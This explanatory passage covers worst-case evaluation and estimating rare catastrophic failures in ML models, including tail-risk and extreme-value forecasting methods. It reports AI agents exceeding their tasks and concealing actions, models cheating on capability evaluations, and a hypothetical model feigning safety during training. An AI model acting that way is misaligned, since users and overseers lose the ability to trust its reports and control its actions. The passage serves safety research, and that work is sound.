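On the other three datasets, the model with the lowest mean error over faults also had the lowest worst-fault error. A developer would usually have chosen the same model for either goal. But the mean weights all eight faults equally, and Windmann and colleagues do not estimate how often each fault occurs. The mean matches the average-case goal only if the faults are equally common.

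The benchmark also contains a case of underspecification. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and the search for settings with three seeds. On data about air quality in Beijing, PatchTST's error without faults stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but under the worst fault it rose by a factor of 1.35, 1.38 or 3.46, depending on the seed. Of 14 settings with nearly the same validation error, four were very sensitive to spikes, and ordinary validation had picked one of these four. But for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the factor varied by less than 0.12 between seeds.

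### Language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so it has far more possible inputs than a sensor with eight faults. Existing lists of failures show that bad behavior occurs but not how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. These cases give a lower bound on how badly agents can behave, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

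Failures can also distort tests of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for cases where a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it as intended. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating appeared in all of its capability evaluations. An average would hide where cheating is concentrated, so someone whose work resembles one scenario needs the rate for that scenario. For example, an average rate of 4 percent over 25 equally weighted scenarios could mean 4 percent in each, or 100 percent in one and none in the rest.

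Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that average scores hide failures in cases where values conflict, people reasonably disagree or important information is missing. They wrote 91 such prompts and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses recognized the difficulty and handled it properly, and 27.2 percent did so at least partly. In one type of failure, a model gave a precise date without asking which definition the user meant, although the answer depended on it. Bao and colleagues chose the prompts to be difficult and describe the study as a demonstration, so the results do not measure how often users encounter these failures.

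### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

If one failure by a powerful system could do irreversible damage, good average performance on the training distribution is not enough. The system may receive inputs unlike those in training, and even a tiny failure rate adds up over many uses. A model that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in ten million will fail about 100 times a day.

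Developers can't prevent every failure, but they can pursue the narrower aim of preventing *malign* failures, in which a model uses its abilities to pursue a harmful end, while accepting ordinary mistakes. This might be easier because effective harm takes skill. Training builds skill only in parts of a model that are active on the training data, so inspectors might find the relevant parts active on that data even if the harmful behavior never appears there.

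The available methods are still far from guaranteeing a model's worst-case behavior. Adversarial training leaves in place any failures that the developers did not find. A formal proof needs a precise definition of harm, which nobody has for a general assistant. Inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal some dangers, but it is hard to show that inspection would reveal all of them in a form people understand.

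People also plan for the worst for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. One reason is that somebody is looking for weaknesses. An attacker or a misaligned AI system can deliberately choose a harmful action, so it doesn't matter that such actions are a small share of all possible actions.

That differs from the claim that training tends to produce misaligned models because most of the models it could produce are misaligned. That claim depends heavily on the share of misaligned models, because training does not search for the worst one. If half of the models it could produce were safe, the developer would have about an even chance of getting a safe one.

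Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is usually false. A method that works under that assumption also works in easier situations. Assuming the worst case is a convenient way for them to avoid relying on details that might change.

Many problems can also justify caution together, even when each is correctly judged unlikely. If a project has 100 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one occurs is 63 percent.

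A final reason to focus on the worst case depends on where extra work helps most. If the chance of success rises along an S-shaped logistic curve with more work, the same small amount of progress adds about 25 times as much to a 50 percent chance as to a 1 or 99 percent chance. Someone who is fairly optimistic should then prepare for conditions worse than expected, where the chance is closer to 50 percent, while a pessimist should work on better-than-expected conditions for the same reason. The argument therefore does not always favor the worst case.

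One objection to worst-case analysis is that it usually makes machine learning problems impossible, for example when an adversary may choose any input the model has never seen. Researchers have to decide which part of the problem to treat as adversarial, and they need to justify that decision as carefully as any other choice of ambiguity set. Low worst-case regret is a more realistic goal than low worst-case risk. A system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the system with the smallest possible worst-case loss may still be unacceptable.

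### Estimating the rate of failures nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up the problem with a model $M$, a detector $C$ that returns 1 for catastrophic outputs, and a distribution $D$ of inputs. The goal is to estimate

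$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))=1\,].$$

This is a mean over $D$ of a loss that is almost always zero, although people call it tail risk. Random tests can estimate it only if failures are common enough to appear in the sample.

The distribution can describe how people search for failures. Even if a team has found none, its process has some small chance of finding one, and that chance is informative. Estimating it could help detect a model that only pretends to be safe during training. Such a model might mistake a test for real use and act harmfully once in a trillion tests, far too rarely for testers to see. A safe model should produce elaborate harmful actions much more rarely than that, so a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish the two.

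The proposed methods look for structure inside the network. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active for 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $10^{-40}$, which is too small to estimate by sampling in practice. This figure depends on the independence assumption, because if the same inputs activate all 20 features, the probability is 1 percent.

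A more systematic version tracks the whole distribution of inputs through the network, approximating the signals at each layer with a normal distribution and computing the mean and covariance at the next, up to the output. If the final signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector responds to values above 6, the estimated probability of a response is about one in a billion. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is similar near the mean, but it gives a probability of about 19 in a million. It would be hard to tell from ordinary inputs which distribution is right that far from the mean.

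The Alignment Research Center describes a deeper flaw. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer about the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that handles each layer separately and cannot trace the computation will treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50 percent chance that they agree.

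At the time, these methods had not done better than *importance sampling*, which oversamples inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then corrects for the oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared both approaches on small language models, where the rare event was a particular next token. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the network's internal signals, and both were better than plain random sampling.

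Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took a more statistical approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a given behavior, even if no sampled answer does. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a power of the number of queries.

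For example, suppose the highest probability is $e^{-20}$ among 100 queries, or about 2 in a billion, and $e^{-10}$ among 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A hundredfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among a million queries is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent, and a user who repeats that query a few hundred times will probably see the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast behaviors such as harmful assistance and power-seeking this way for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

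Forecasts of this kind require that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's estimates have the same limitation, because they apply only to the distribution $D$ that the testers specify. Testers can broaden $D$ by adding noise to ordinary inputs or by having other AI systems write more realistic dangerous cases. But very broad distributions consist mostly of inputs that nobody will send, and a model might respond to some future event that the testers cannot foresee or imitate. The Alignment Research Center concludes that testers would then have to understand the inputs the model will receive as well as the model does.
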